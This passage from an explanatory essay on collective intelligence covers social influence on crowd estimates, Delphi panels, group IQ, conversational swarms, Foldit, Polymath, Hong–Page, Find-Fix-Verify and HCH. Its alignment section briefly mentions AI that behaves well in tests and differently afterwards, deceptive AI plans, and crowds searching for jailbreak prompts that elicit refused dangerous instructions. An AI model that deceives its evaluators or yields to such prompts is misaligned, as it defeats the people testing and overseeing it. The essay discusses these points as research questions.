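In a star-shaped network, the central person's opinion matters far more than anyone's stubbornness. Suppose the other 39 people average 90, the truth is 100, and everyone has an α of 0.5. If the central person says 60, the others' average falls to 75 after one revision, and if the central person says 120, it rises to 105. The guess of 120 is further from the truth than the others' original average, but it improves that average because it errs in the opposite direction.

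Group size explains some of the apparent conflict with the Zurich experiment. Simulations by Becker and colleagues suggest that that experiment was too small to detect the improvement they found, and Centola puts the minimum at about 30 people per network. The two studies also differ in emphasis. Lorenz and colleagues were concerned about lost variety and false confidence, and the larger experiment by Becker and colleagues confirmed that variety falls.

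The first guesses also matter. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modelling paper, argues that influence can't be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how varied and how accurate the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested a similar idea on data from four experiments, including the two described here. The data covered 2,885 people and 687 group estimates.

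They represent a centralised group's answer as

ω × (central person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (average of all guesses)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when one person decides. Decentralised groups did better when the first guesses followed a normal distribution. When a few guesses were far too high, centralised groups did better.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 2,000. The mean is 290. Now give a randomly chosen person extra influence, with ω = 1/3. There is a 90% chance of choosing one of the nine, which lowers the group's answer to 227, and a 10% chance of choosing the person who said 2,000, which raises it to 860. The centralised group is closer to the truth nine times out of ten, but its average squared error is twice that of the simple mean. Almaatouq and colleagues mostly count how often a group comes closer, and they acknowledge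 that other measures can give different results. Anyone who could collect the first guesses could instead take their median, which here is exactly 100.

Influence should not be expected to help on some questions. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments with questions that have a compelling but wrong answer. Groups easily went wrong on these, even though people could work out the right answer by logic. Participants who first admitted that they were unsure learned more from others than those who were confidently wrong. On such questions the stubborn people may be the mistaken ones, the opposite of the pattern that helped the decentralised networks. Yes-or-no questions carry a similar risk, because influence usually strengthens whichever side starts with a majority.

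### Estimating a number and solving a problem

When everyone in a group starts thinking alike, the group loses more if it is designing something than if it is estimating a quantity. Errors in estimates of an ox's weight can cancel out when averaged, but averaging bad bridge designs does not produce a good one, so a design group needs to find at least one good solution.

Centola describes the standard model of this kind of problem, which represents a solution as a string of N yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on K other choices. When K is zero, a team that keeps making single changes that help will always reach the best solution. When K is larger, a change may help only in combination with others, so the team can get stuck on a solution that no single change improves, even though a very different one would be much better.

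In simulations, people look at their contacts' solutions and copy any that are better than their own. On simple problems, a network in which everyone sees everyone works best because good ideas spread fastest. On complex problems, the same network tends to fail because everyone copies the first decent solution and nobody keeps working on alternatives that start badly but would have become better. If people see only a few neighbours, the first solution spreads more slowly and the alternatives have time to develop.

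An early experiment with paid online workers playing a video game gave inconsistent results. Centola attributes this partly to the participants and partly to the game, because it let players see which solutions were popular everywhere. A later experiment recruited graduate and professional data scientists for eight competitions. The fully connected teams never found the best solution, while half of the teams with sparse networks did. This result fits the simulations well, though it comes from only eight competitions.

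Researchers disagree more about the effect of a central group. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people in which a central core improved problem-solving. Because people at the edge could not share information directly with each other, the core acted as a bottleneck that protected them from harmful influence. Centola prefers sparse networks for a similar reason. Both arguments depend on keeping people apart long enough to develop different ideas, which a hub can do if it does not simply broadcast its own.

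Organisations often don't know in advance which kind of problem they have, so Centola suggests a decentralised network with a moderate number of links per person, which should work for complex problems and also improve estimates. He co-authored the 2017 experiment, and much of the evidence for his view of estimation comes from his own research group.

### The Delphi method and small-group debate

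Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts learn from one another without the social pressure of a meeting. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes its four features:

- Anonymity: experts answer private questionnaires, so nobody has to contradict a superior in public.
- Iteration: they answer the same questions more than once and can change their minds.
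- Controlled feedback: before each new round they receive a summary of the previous one, which may include individual estimates, statistics or arguments.
- Aggregation: the organisers combine the final answers, usually with a mean or median.

The same paper cites a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate than no feedback. In an experiment published in 1973, Gustafson and colleagues found that written feedback did not help but open discussion did. Their groups were small, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from written feedback. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest instead that the results differ because talkative people dominate a free discussion, which makes it a centralised network, whereas Delphi gives everyone a more equal say. Which method works better would then depend on the first guesses.

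Numbers alone also leave out people's reasons. In the boiler example, a neighbour who explains that the favourable review came from the manufacturer gives much more useful information than one who simply doesn't buy.

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues tested a way to let people share reasons while preserving independence. They asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, agreed on an answer, and gave revised individual estimates.

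The average of the groups' agreed answers was much more accurate than the average of the first, independent guesses. Combining the answers of four groups, or 20 people, gave a better estimate than averaging the guesses of thousands of individuals. Participants said sharing arguments was an important part of their discussions. The groups did not hear each other, so a persuasive but mistaken speaker could mislead only four other people, and different groups' mistakes could still cancel out.

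These were factual questions with numerical answers, and the audience had little reason to argue for a particular answer. A committee deciding whose budget to cut might not get the same benefit from talking. But if an organiser has 100 people and an hour, these results suggest that 20 separate conversations would work better than one large meeting.

### Are some groups better at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They studied 699 people working in groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

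Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called *c*, explained more than 40% of the variation in performance. It also predicted how well groups did on a separate, more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

Individual intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. The correlation between *c* and the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, and with the most intelligent member's score it was 0.19. According to the summary in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), groups scored higher when members were better at reading other people's feelings, when they took more equal turns in conversation and when the group included more women. The last effect was largely due to women scoring higher on the test of social sensitivity.

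In *The structure of group task performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from this and later studies and found only weak evidence for a general factor, which explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also pointed out that groups making hardly any effort would do badly at everything, which could create correlations between tasks even if no general ability existed. If they are right, there may be no single group ability for individual intelligence to explain.

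Bates and Gupta (2017) accepted that groups differ in general ability but disagreed about the cause. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women in a group or from more equal turn-taking.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. Riedl and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, again found a general factor that predicted performance on other tasks. Individual skill contributed, but how members worked together mattered more.

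This analysis is large enough that the factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of one data set. It is less clear how much individual ability matters, since estimates range from almost not at all to almost entirely. Some of this disagreement may come from the samples. If the groups in a study have similar average ability, then ability cannot explain much of the difference in their performance, however useful it is.

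Even a well-established *c* factor would not show that groups outperform individuals. It compares groups with other groups, so it could help a manager choose between two teams but not between a team and its best member.

### Voting and pulling in real time

Some designers have tried to replace conversation with a system in which everyone influences the answer continuously. *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* (Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues, 2002) tested an early version on 57 students, who played a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles both alone and in groups. In the groups, everyone voted on each move, and the computer made the most popular one. Students could see the votes as they came in and change their own.

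On the harder puzzles, the groups clearly outperformed the average student working alone, but not the best one. They used about 10 more moves than necessary, compared with 41 for the average student and about 14 for the best, and the difference between the groups and the best student was not statistically significant. The groups were also much slower, taking about 200 seconds for a hard puzzle instead of 57.

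Louis Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, built its first "human swarms" around a shared puck on a screen. The puck starts in the middle, with the possible answers around the edge. Each person uses a small on-screen magnet to pull it towards an answer. Everyone sees the puck move and can change direction or pull harder until it reaches an answer or time runs out. People who feel strongly can keep pulling for their first choice, while those who don't mind much can switch to a second.

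Rosenberg and co-authors, some of them at Stanford, report in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (2018) that a small group of radiologists using this method made 33% fewer errors in diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays than they did individually. The group was also 22% more accurate than a Stanford AI system of the time, though that system is a much weaker benchmark now.

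### Conversational swarms

With a puck, a group can only choose among answers listed in advance. Rosenberg's newer method, conversational swarm intelligence, lets people discuss a question in their own words. Unanimous AI's *Unleashing Collective Superintelligence* explains that conversations work best with four to seven people and break down as groups approach 20, because each person gets less time to speak and has to wait longer to reply.

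The software therefore divides a large group into many small ones. A thousand people might become 200 groups of five, each in its own chat room. An AI agent in each room summarises the main points and passes them to agents in other rooms, which raise them in conversation as a human member would. A good argument can spread from room to room without anyone following all 200 conversations.

This resembles the sparse networks that worked well for complex problems, except that a language model, rather than people, selects which arguments to pass on and rewords them. Its errors and biases can therefore affect every room.

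The company's best-known result is a group IQ score. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports results on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. People who took the test alone averaged 45.6% correct, while groups of about 35 using the company's Thinkscape software averaged 80.5%. The company converts the group score into an IQ of 128, in the 97th percentile, compared with 100 for the average individual.

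The 28-point gain compares a group with its average member, which is an easy standard to beat. In a random sample of 35 people, the highest IQ will typically be about 131, so a group score of 128 is roughly what the best member would get alone. Combining answers could still be useful, because the group can reach that score without knowing who its best member is.

A simple vote would also raise the score. Each question has eight possible answers. If 40% of people choose the right one and the others spread their choices over the seven wrong ones, the right answer gets the most votes even though most people are wrong. The 28-point figure combines this effect with that of the conversation. To separate the two, researchers need to compare the swarm with a vote among the same number of people working alone.

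Other tests mostly measured how people used the system. In a 2023 study at Carnegie Mellon University with about 50 people, participants contributed 50% more content each in Thinkscape than in an ordinary chat room. Unanimous AI also reports that 83% of users preferred Thinkscape. Neither result shows whether groups made better decisions.

Unanimous AI sells the software, so it has a financial interest in the results. Its staff ran or co-wrote most of the studies, including the IQ study with Carnegie Mellon, and the company chose many of the tasks and comparisons. The results may still be right, but independent researchers could run a stronger test by randomly assigning people to a conversational swarm, a Delphi panel, separate groups of five or a simple vote, and giving them all the same questions and the same amount of time.

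## Many people searching for a solution at once

A group that searches in parallel needs only one of its members to succeed, provided that somebody can recognise a good solution.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

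1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success when p is one in a thousand, but have only a 1% chance when p is one in a million. For an even chance of success, a group needs about 0.69/p attempts, which is roughly 700 in the first case and 700,000 in the second. A large crowd can therefore probably solve a problem that each member would probably fail to solve alone, but it barely helps when the problem is far beyond all its members.

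Attempts that share a blind spot are not independent. Suppose everyone has learned the same methods, and those methods cannot work on one problem in five. If each attempt at the other problems has a 0.00125 chance of success, the average across all problems is still one in a thousand. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the crowd solves nearly all the problems its methods can solve and none of the others, or about 80% overall, and a million more attempts would not raise the share above 80%.

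The group also has to know when it has succeeded. Suppose a check accepts every right answer, but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p/[p + f(1 − p)]

If one attempt in a thousand is right (p) and the check passes 1% of wrong answers (f), 10,000 attempts produce about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. More attempts would produce more of both and leave the 9% unchanged. To raise it above 90%, f has to fall to about one in ten thousand, and it has to fall further if right answers are rarer. Consistent with this, *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members work separately, concludes that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

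Teams of AI agents now run searches like these on problems as hard as the Navier–Stokes equations. The older human cases below no longer show the most a search can find, but they are still useful evidence about how to organise one.

### Foldit and the monkey virus protein

In the online game Foldit, players bend and twist a protein and score points for more physically plausible shapes. The game grew out of a project that used volunteers' computers to calculate how proteins fold. A screen saver showed the calculation in progress, and the biochemist David Baker recalls in *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers began writing in to say they could do better themselves.

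The game's best-known success was solving the structure of a protease, a protein-cutting enzyme, from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had X-ray data from crystals of the enzyme, but to work out its structure they needed a starting model that was already close to the right shape. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that every attempt had failed, whether with models of related proteins, an earlier model of the same protein, or software with an outstanding record on difficult structures.

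In December 2010 the researchers gave the players the problem, ten rough models to start from, and three weeks to work. The players generated more than a million models. One fitted the X-ray data well enough to solve the structure, which the researchers then refined.

That model came from a group of players called the Contenders. Jaskolski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) list the group as a co-author of the structure's entry in a public database. Three of its members had worked in turn, each improving the previous one's model. The groups therefore searched in parallel, but people within the winning group built on each other's work. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared these two arrangements in simulations and experiments, and found that the better one depends on how complex the problem is and how skilled the people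 are.

The Contenders came only third in the game's own rankings, according to the puzzle's page, Foldit's *390* (2010). Players used the game's score to decide which changes to keep, but identifying the solution required the X-ray data.

The players succeeded where specialists and their software had failed, though this doesn't prove that no individual could have done it. Michelucci (2016), in *Human Computation and Convergence*, notes that only the very best of thousands of players' solutions have beaten machine-generated ones, and calls Foldit a "winner-takes-all" system. Foldit players later succeeded again. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest to model another protein from X-ray data, in which a team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure, ahead of trained crystallographers, undergraduates and automatic software.

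AI has since taken over much of the original task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold overtook the players at predicting the structures of existing proteins, and Foldit's developers built AlphaFold into the game. Players now design new proteins and repair flawed published structures.

*Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) reports on 58 of these repair puzzles, each open for a week. Players submitted an average of about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. Software picked out the hundred best distinct ones, refined them and chose a winner. In 43 of the 58 cases, starting from the players' model gave a better overall structure than starting from the published one. The improvement was mainly in the chemistry and geometry, such as fewer overlapping atoms. The fit to the experimental data improved significantly in four cases and worsened significantly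 in another four.

One player, Galaxie, produced the best solution to ten of the 58 puzzles, so the crowd again depended heavily on a few strong members. Some winning solutions came entirely from scripts and automated tools, which suggests that software could take over much of this work too.

### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group of people could do mathematical research together in public. As a test, he chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a noughts and crosses grid with many dimensions. The theorem says that if the grid has enough dimensions, any set containing a fixed fraction of its cells, however small, must include a complete line. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. He asked people to post small, unfinished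 ideas instead of going away to work on them alone.

Over the next 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. They published the proof under the collective name D.H.J. Polymath.

A handful of professional mathematicians did most of the sustained work, so this was not really a crowd, even though anyone could join. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The open format let them see and correct half-formed ideas within hours, and let people with just one useful remark contribute it. Nobody knows how long Gowers or Tao would have taken alone, so the project is better evidence that open collaboration can work than that it outperforms its best member.

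Mathematics suits this kind of search because other people can check a proof line by line, whoever suggested it.

### Kasparov against the World

Chess moves are harder to check. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, began an internet game against a "World Team" that chose each of its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. In a similar game in 1996, the crowd had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov. This time the organisers recruited four strong young players to recommend moves and set up a discussion forum. The players had two days for each pair of moves.

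One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, became the team's real organiser. She kept a branching record of possible continuations, and added suggestions and refutations from the forum so that people did not repeat each other's work. Grandmasters in St Petersburg also sent her ideas. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters chose her recommendation every time, even when the other three agreed on a different move.

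Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He had occasional help from two assistants, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Analysts later calculated that the position after the World Team's 50th move was a draw with best play. The team lost the draw on move 54, when voters chose a mistaken move that Krush had recommended. The other three advisers had recommended moves that would have held the draw.

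By then the team had found the right moves but had no reliable way to recognise them. The chess programs of 1999 were useless in that position, and most voters could not judge it, so they trusted the person who had usually been right. A few votes earlier, 15% of voters had chosen a move that would have lost at once to correct play.

The organised crowd therefore missed the middle bar if Kasparov is the individual to beat. It may have played better than any of its members would have alone, since even Krush relied on other people's analysis, but one game is not enough to tell.

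### Open innovation contests

Companies use parallel search when they offer a prize for solving a problem and let anyone try. InnoCentive, a website launched in 2001, publishes scientific problems on behalf of firms. Karim Lakhani and colleagues studied 166 problems that 26 firms had posted after failing to solve them in their own laboratories. On average, about 240 people looked at each problem in detail and about ten submitted a solution. The outsiders solved roughly 30% of the problems.

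Most winners adapted something they had already worked on. The contests succeeded mainly by finding a person for whom the problem was fairly easy, so they would help less with a problem that is hard for everyone. The firms could also judge proposed solutions well because they could test them in the laboratory before paying.

In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, an automatically scored contest that offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings 10% more accurately than the company's own software. More than 40,000 teams registered, and reaching the target took nearly three years. Netflix held back some ratings for the final test, so teams could not win by tailoring their predictions to the public leaderboard.

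No team in the Netflix Prize reached the target alone. The winner was a merger of three teams that combined the predictions of hundreds of models. Another merged team achieved the same score but submitted it 20 minutes later. Teams that had started out searching separately ended up averaging their models' predictions, which worked because the best models made different mistakes.

Such contests are cheap for the sponsor, which pays only the winner even though the entrants' total effort can be many times what the prize would buy.

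### The Hong–Page theorem

If attempts that share a blind spot add little, a team of people who think differently might find more than a team of the best people. Lu Hong and Scott Page expressed this idea mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, a problem solver is a fixed rule that turns a starting answer into another answer. The theorem needs these assumptions:

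- Everyone agrees on the value of each possible answer. There are finitely many answers, one of them is the best, and no two have the same value.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse, and nobody can improve on their own result by trying again.
- Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best answer.
- Whenever an answer is not the best, at least one solver can improve it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
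- Members of a team take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can make an improvement.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver, and a team can contain several copies of the same one.

Under the theorem's conditions, there are team and pool sizes for which a team drawn at random will outperform an equally large team of the best solvers from a bigger random pool.

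*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* gives an example with four possible answers and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

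Solver 1 is the best individual, but gets stuck at b. A hundred copies of solver 1 get stuck there too. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d, so the two together always find the best answer.

Solvers 2 and 3 together beat solver 1 on the paper's own measure of performance, because they always reach at least c and average 0.81. The paper is therefore wrong that no team can beat solver 1 without including it. The sensible idea behind the theorem is that two weaker solvers who get stuck in different places can beat the strongest one.

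### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was false as published and trivial once corrected. It was false because it omitted the condition that no two answers have the same value. Without that condition, a solver can move from one answer to an equally good one, and the team can keep cycling through the same answers without improving.

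She explains why the corrected version is trivial by using a die to pick from six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who by assumption can always find the best answer together. Taking the best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls will produce 50 copies of the same solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random team wins because it contains all six solvers, including the best one.

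Page had applied the theorem to a firm choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants, and advised the firm to seek diversity instead of simply ranking people by ability. Thompson replies that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because no firm can hire 50 identical copies of its best applicant. Equally skilled colleagues would also divide the work between them. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* makes the same point with the example of a magic wand that could produce a hundred copies of Terence Tao, 99 of which would be useless under the theorem's assumptions.

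Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is harder to dismiss than their theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They arranged 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each solver had three numbers. A solver with 12, 4 and 5 would look 12 places ahead and move there if the value was higher, then do the same for 4 places and 5 places, and repeat until none of the three led to a higher value. Team members took turns, as in the theorem.

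Across 1,000 rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers tended to share the same numbers, so they looked in the same places. On one ring, all nine of the best solvers used both 12 and 4.

Thompson ran the simulation too and got the same result, but attributed it to randomness. When she chose teams to be as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues answer that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. They also report two replies to Thompson. Page showed that the missing condition is easy to add, and Kuehn argued that her other objections do little to weaken political theorists' use of the result.

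Grim and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the values are random, so a solver who does well on one ring is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next, and the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. Real experts can use what they learned on one problem to solve similar ones. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring answers similar in value, solvers who did well on one ring tended to do well on others of the same kind, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse teams. Diverse teams could regain the advantage when there were more search methods to choose from.

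The theorem and the simulation therefore support only the claim that someone who searches differently may add more than another person who searches like the best member, if people can build on one another's partial solutions and can tell when an answer has improved. Neither result justifies choosing a team at random or replacing experts with non-experts. They also have no direct bearing on demographic diversity, although people have cited the work to support university diversity requirements and in a brief to the US Supreme Court. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models cannot reliably show when.

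### Could a crowd do alignment research?

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have hoped for a game like Foldit for their own field. The field has few experienced researchers, and Foldit showed that people without scientific training can help solve a specialist problem if someone turns it into a good enough game.

Alignment is hard to crowdsource mainly because proposals can't be scored automatically. A Foldit player learns immediately whether a change has helped, and researchers can check the final model against X-ray data. Nobody has a comparable test for a proposal to keep a very capable AI system safe. A proposal may work on today's models and fail on later ones, and a system that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards. Experts would have to read each proposal and would often disagree about it. Ten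 thousand proposals would give them much more to read and might bring them no closer to a solution.

One proposal is to check a plan written by an AI system by seeing whether people agree on it. Organisers would make many altered copies of the plan and ask a different person to improve each one. If people did not arrive at the same plan, the organisers would treat the original with suspicion. The proposal's author acknowledges that this could be too slow and expensive, and that people might reconstruct a deceptive plan with the deception intact. Agreement is also weak evidence when everyone has the same blind spot.

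Crowds are better suited to the parts of the work that have a clear test. For example, thousands of people can try at once to find a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions it is supposed to refuse, and the developer can see which prompts worked.

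## Splitting a problem into small tasks

A designer can divide a problem among many people or AI agents instead of having each one attempt the whole problem, as in a parallel search. Computer scientists call this human computation when people carry out the steps of an algorithm that coordinates their work. If the division works, nobody has to be able to solve the whole problem, or even understand it.

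### Two early systems

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn built the best-known early examples. In the ESP Game, which he and Laura Dabbish presented in 2004, two strangers saw the same picture online and scored points when they both typed the same word. They could not communicate, so their best strategy was to describe the picture, and a word they agreed on was probably a good label for it.

Von Ahn's reCAPTCHA had people transcribe words from scanned pages while they proved to a website that they were human. It showed each person two distorted words, one already known and one that text-recognition software had failed to read. Anyone who typed the known word correctly had probably read the other correctly too, and the system accepted a reading once enough people agreed on it.

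Both systems used tasks so small that people needed no context, and both treated agreement between strangers as a sign that an answer was right. Editing a document is harder to organise this way, because there are many good ways to rewrite a sentence and two editors will rarely choose the same one.

### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent editing jobs to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The researchers found that about 30% of the work on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes and corrected a single letter. Others did too much, including one who replaced the word "dominant" with a string of ten synonyms.

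The researchers' solution was to split each job into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, the software did the following:

- Find: ten workers marked passages that could be shorter, and the software kept any passage that at least 20% of them had marked.
- Fix: five workers rewrote each passage. They could read the whole paragraph but edit only that passage, and they also said whether it could go altogether.
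- Verify: five new workers flagged rewrites that had bad grammar or changed the meaning, and a majority vote removed them. Nobody could vote on their own work.

The software then combined the surviving rewrites to reach the length the user chose. Separating the first two stages kept lazy workers from picking the easiest problem and ignoring the rest. It also let the software identify which edits were alternative solutions to the same problem.

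On five test documents, the system cut the text to 78–90% of its original length. An average paragraph cost $1.41, of which 55 cents went on finding passages to shorten, 48 cents on rewriting them and 38 cents on checking the rewrites. The work took about two minutes, but people typically took 18.5 minutes to accept the tasks. Shortening one 272-word blog post took 158 workers. Aniket Kittur wrote in a commentary published with Bernstein, Little and colleagues' 2015 version of *Soylent* that the time needed to recruit a worker had fallen from minutes to seconds.

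The final vote reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites only from 29% to 20%. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters caught 19 of these but also rejected 15 good ones. A majority of five would have done much better if the voters had been independent and usually right, so some of the mistakes were probably hard for anyone to spot.

The proofreading version did better, finding 33 of 49 errors and correcting 29 of them. Word's checker found 15, and the two together found 82%. But Word's 2010 grammar checker is a low standard, and the researchers did not compare the crowd with one good editor. A language model can now do both jobs in seconds.

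Splitting the work also created new mistakes. In one technical sentence, one worker cut a main phrase while another, working on a different passage, cut a matching phrase in brackets. Either cut would have been fine if both workers had made the same choice.

### How errors pile up

A more general problem is that the chance of failure grows with the number of tasks in a chain. If each step is right with probability p and any mistake ruins the result, a chain of s steps finishes correctly with probability pˢ. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 0.004% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

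Voting at every step can fix this. Three independent workers who are each right 99% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 0.03% of the time, according to Condorcet's formula for majority votes. The table shows how often the whole chain finishes correctly with workers this accurate.

| Workers per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 3 | 74% | Practically never |
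| 5 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 99.97% | 71% |
| 9 | Over 99.99% | 99% |

A chain a thousand times longer needs only a few more workers per step, but the workers have to vote after each step. If three people each did all 1,000 steps alone and then compared final answers, the chance that at least two were right would be about one in 180 million.

These figures assume that workers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming with instructions so misleading that nine workers in ten get it wrong. Each worker could still be right 99% of the time overall. But adding voters doesn't help at a misleading step, because most of them will get it wrong. A chain of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such step, so it will fail about that often however many workers vote.

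*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model for nine AI workers, in which a hidden shared failure changes everyone's error rate at once. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats correlation as a matter of degree. From its formula, even an unlimited number of voters deciding by majority would be wrong with probability

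Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, e is one agent's error rate and ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies to err. If e is 1% and ρ is 0.5, the error rate never falls below 0.05%. A chain of 1,000 steps would then succeed at most 61% of the time, compared with 99% for just five independent voters.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists several reasons why AI agents can make the same mistakes: shared training, prompts that push all the agents towards the same answer, and the agents' influence on one another.

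### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Find-Fix-Verify has stages that its designers worked out in advance. For most hard problems, nobody knows the right stages, so the workers would have to split the problem themselves. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the theoretical limit of this approach, which he calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose a man called Hugh has an hour to answer a question and can ask a machine smaller questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had an hour and the same machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. If the question is how a city should prepare for floods, he might ask one copy which districts are lowest and another what barriers cost. The second copy might ask others about concrete, pumps and labour.

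If each copy consults ten more and the tree stops six levels below Hugh, it contains 1,111,111 people. If each person works for only an hour, their work adds up to about 127 years of continuous thought.

Nobody can copy a person, so practical versions would train an AI system to predict what the person would say. This training requires examples, and it is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes than of what they do in ten years. If short pieces of work add up to long ones, developers could build a very capable system from parts that each imitate a sensible person doing a simple task, which is why the idea interests alignment researchers.

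The main argument that HCH could give superhuman answers is that it has unlimited time and labour. The copies also share goals, so they have no reason to hide information or compete for promotion, as employees sometimes do. Since a person with pen and paper can follow the rules of any computer program, a large enough tree could in principle run any program, including one much more intelligent than Hugh.

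Critics think the last argument proves too much. They say that if the copies only follow rules, the intelligence comes from the program, which somebody still has to invent. The copies also wouldn't understand what they were computing, so Hugh's good intentions would not make the result safe.

Another objection is that some insights can't be reached by splitting the work into small tasks. Suppose the copies know only arithmetic and could learn basic algebra in the time they have. Solving the problem may require an idea that makes sense only to someone who has studied calculus for a year. One copy can leave notes for the next, but each reader has to start from the beginning, and no copy ever learns enough to have the idea. Christiano replies that even people with little time should eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He regards this as a disagreement about how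 well thinking can be divided, and hopes that experiments will settle it.

Splitting a problem also loses context. When a business owner asks a lawyer to draft a contract, the owner doesn't know which details to mention and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask. Someone who knew both the business and the law would probably write a better contract.

Even simple votes can lose information in this way. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* considers nine workers who report to three team leaders. If two teams vote yes by two to one and the third votes no unanimously, two of the three leaders report yes, although five of the nine workers said no. The problem disappears if the leaders report the vote counts instead of only the winner.

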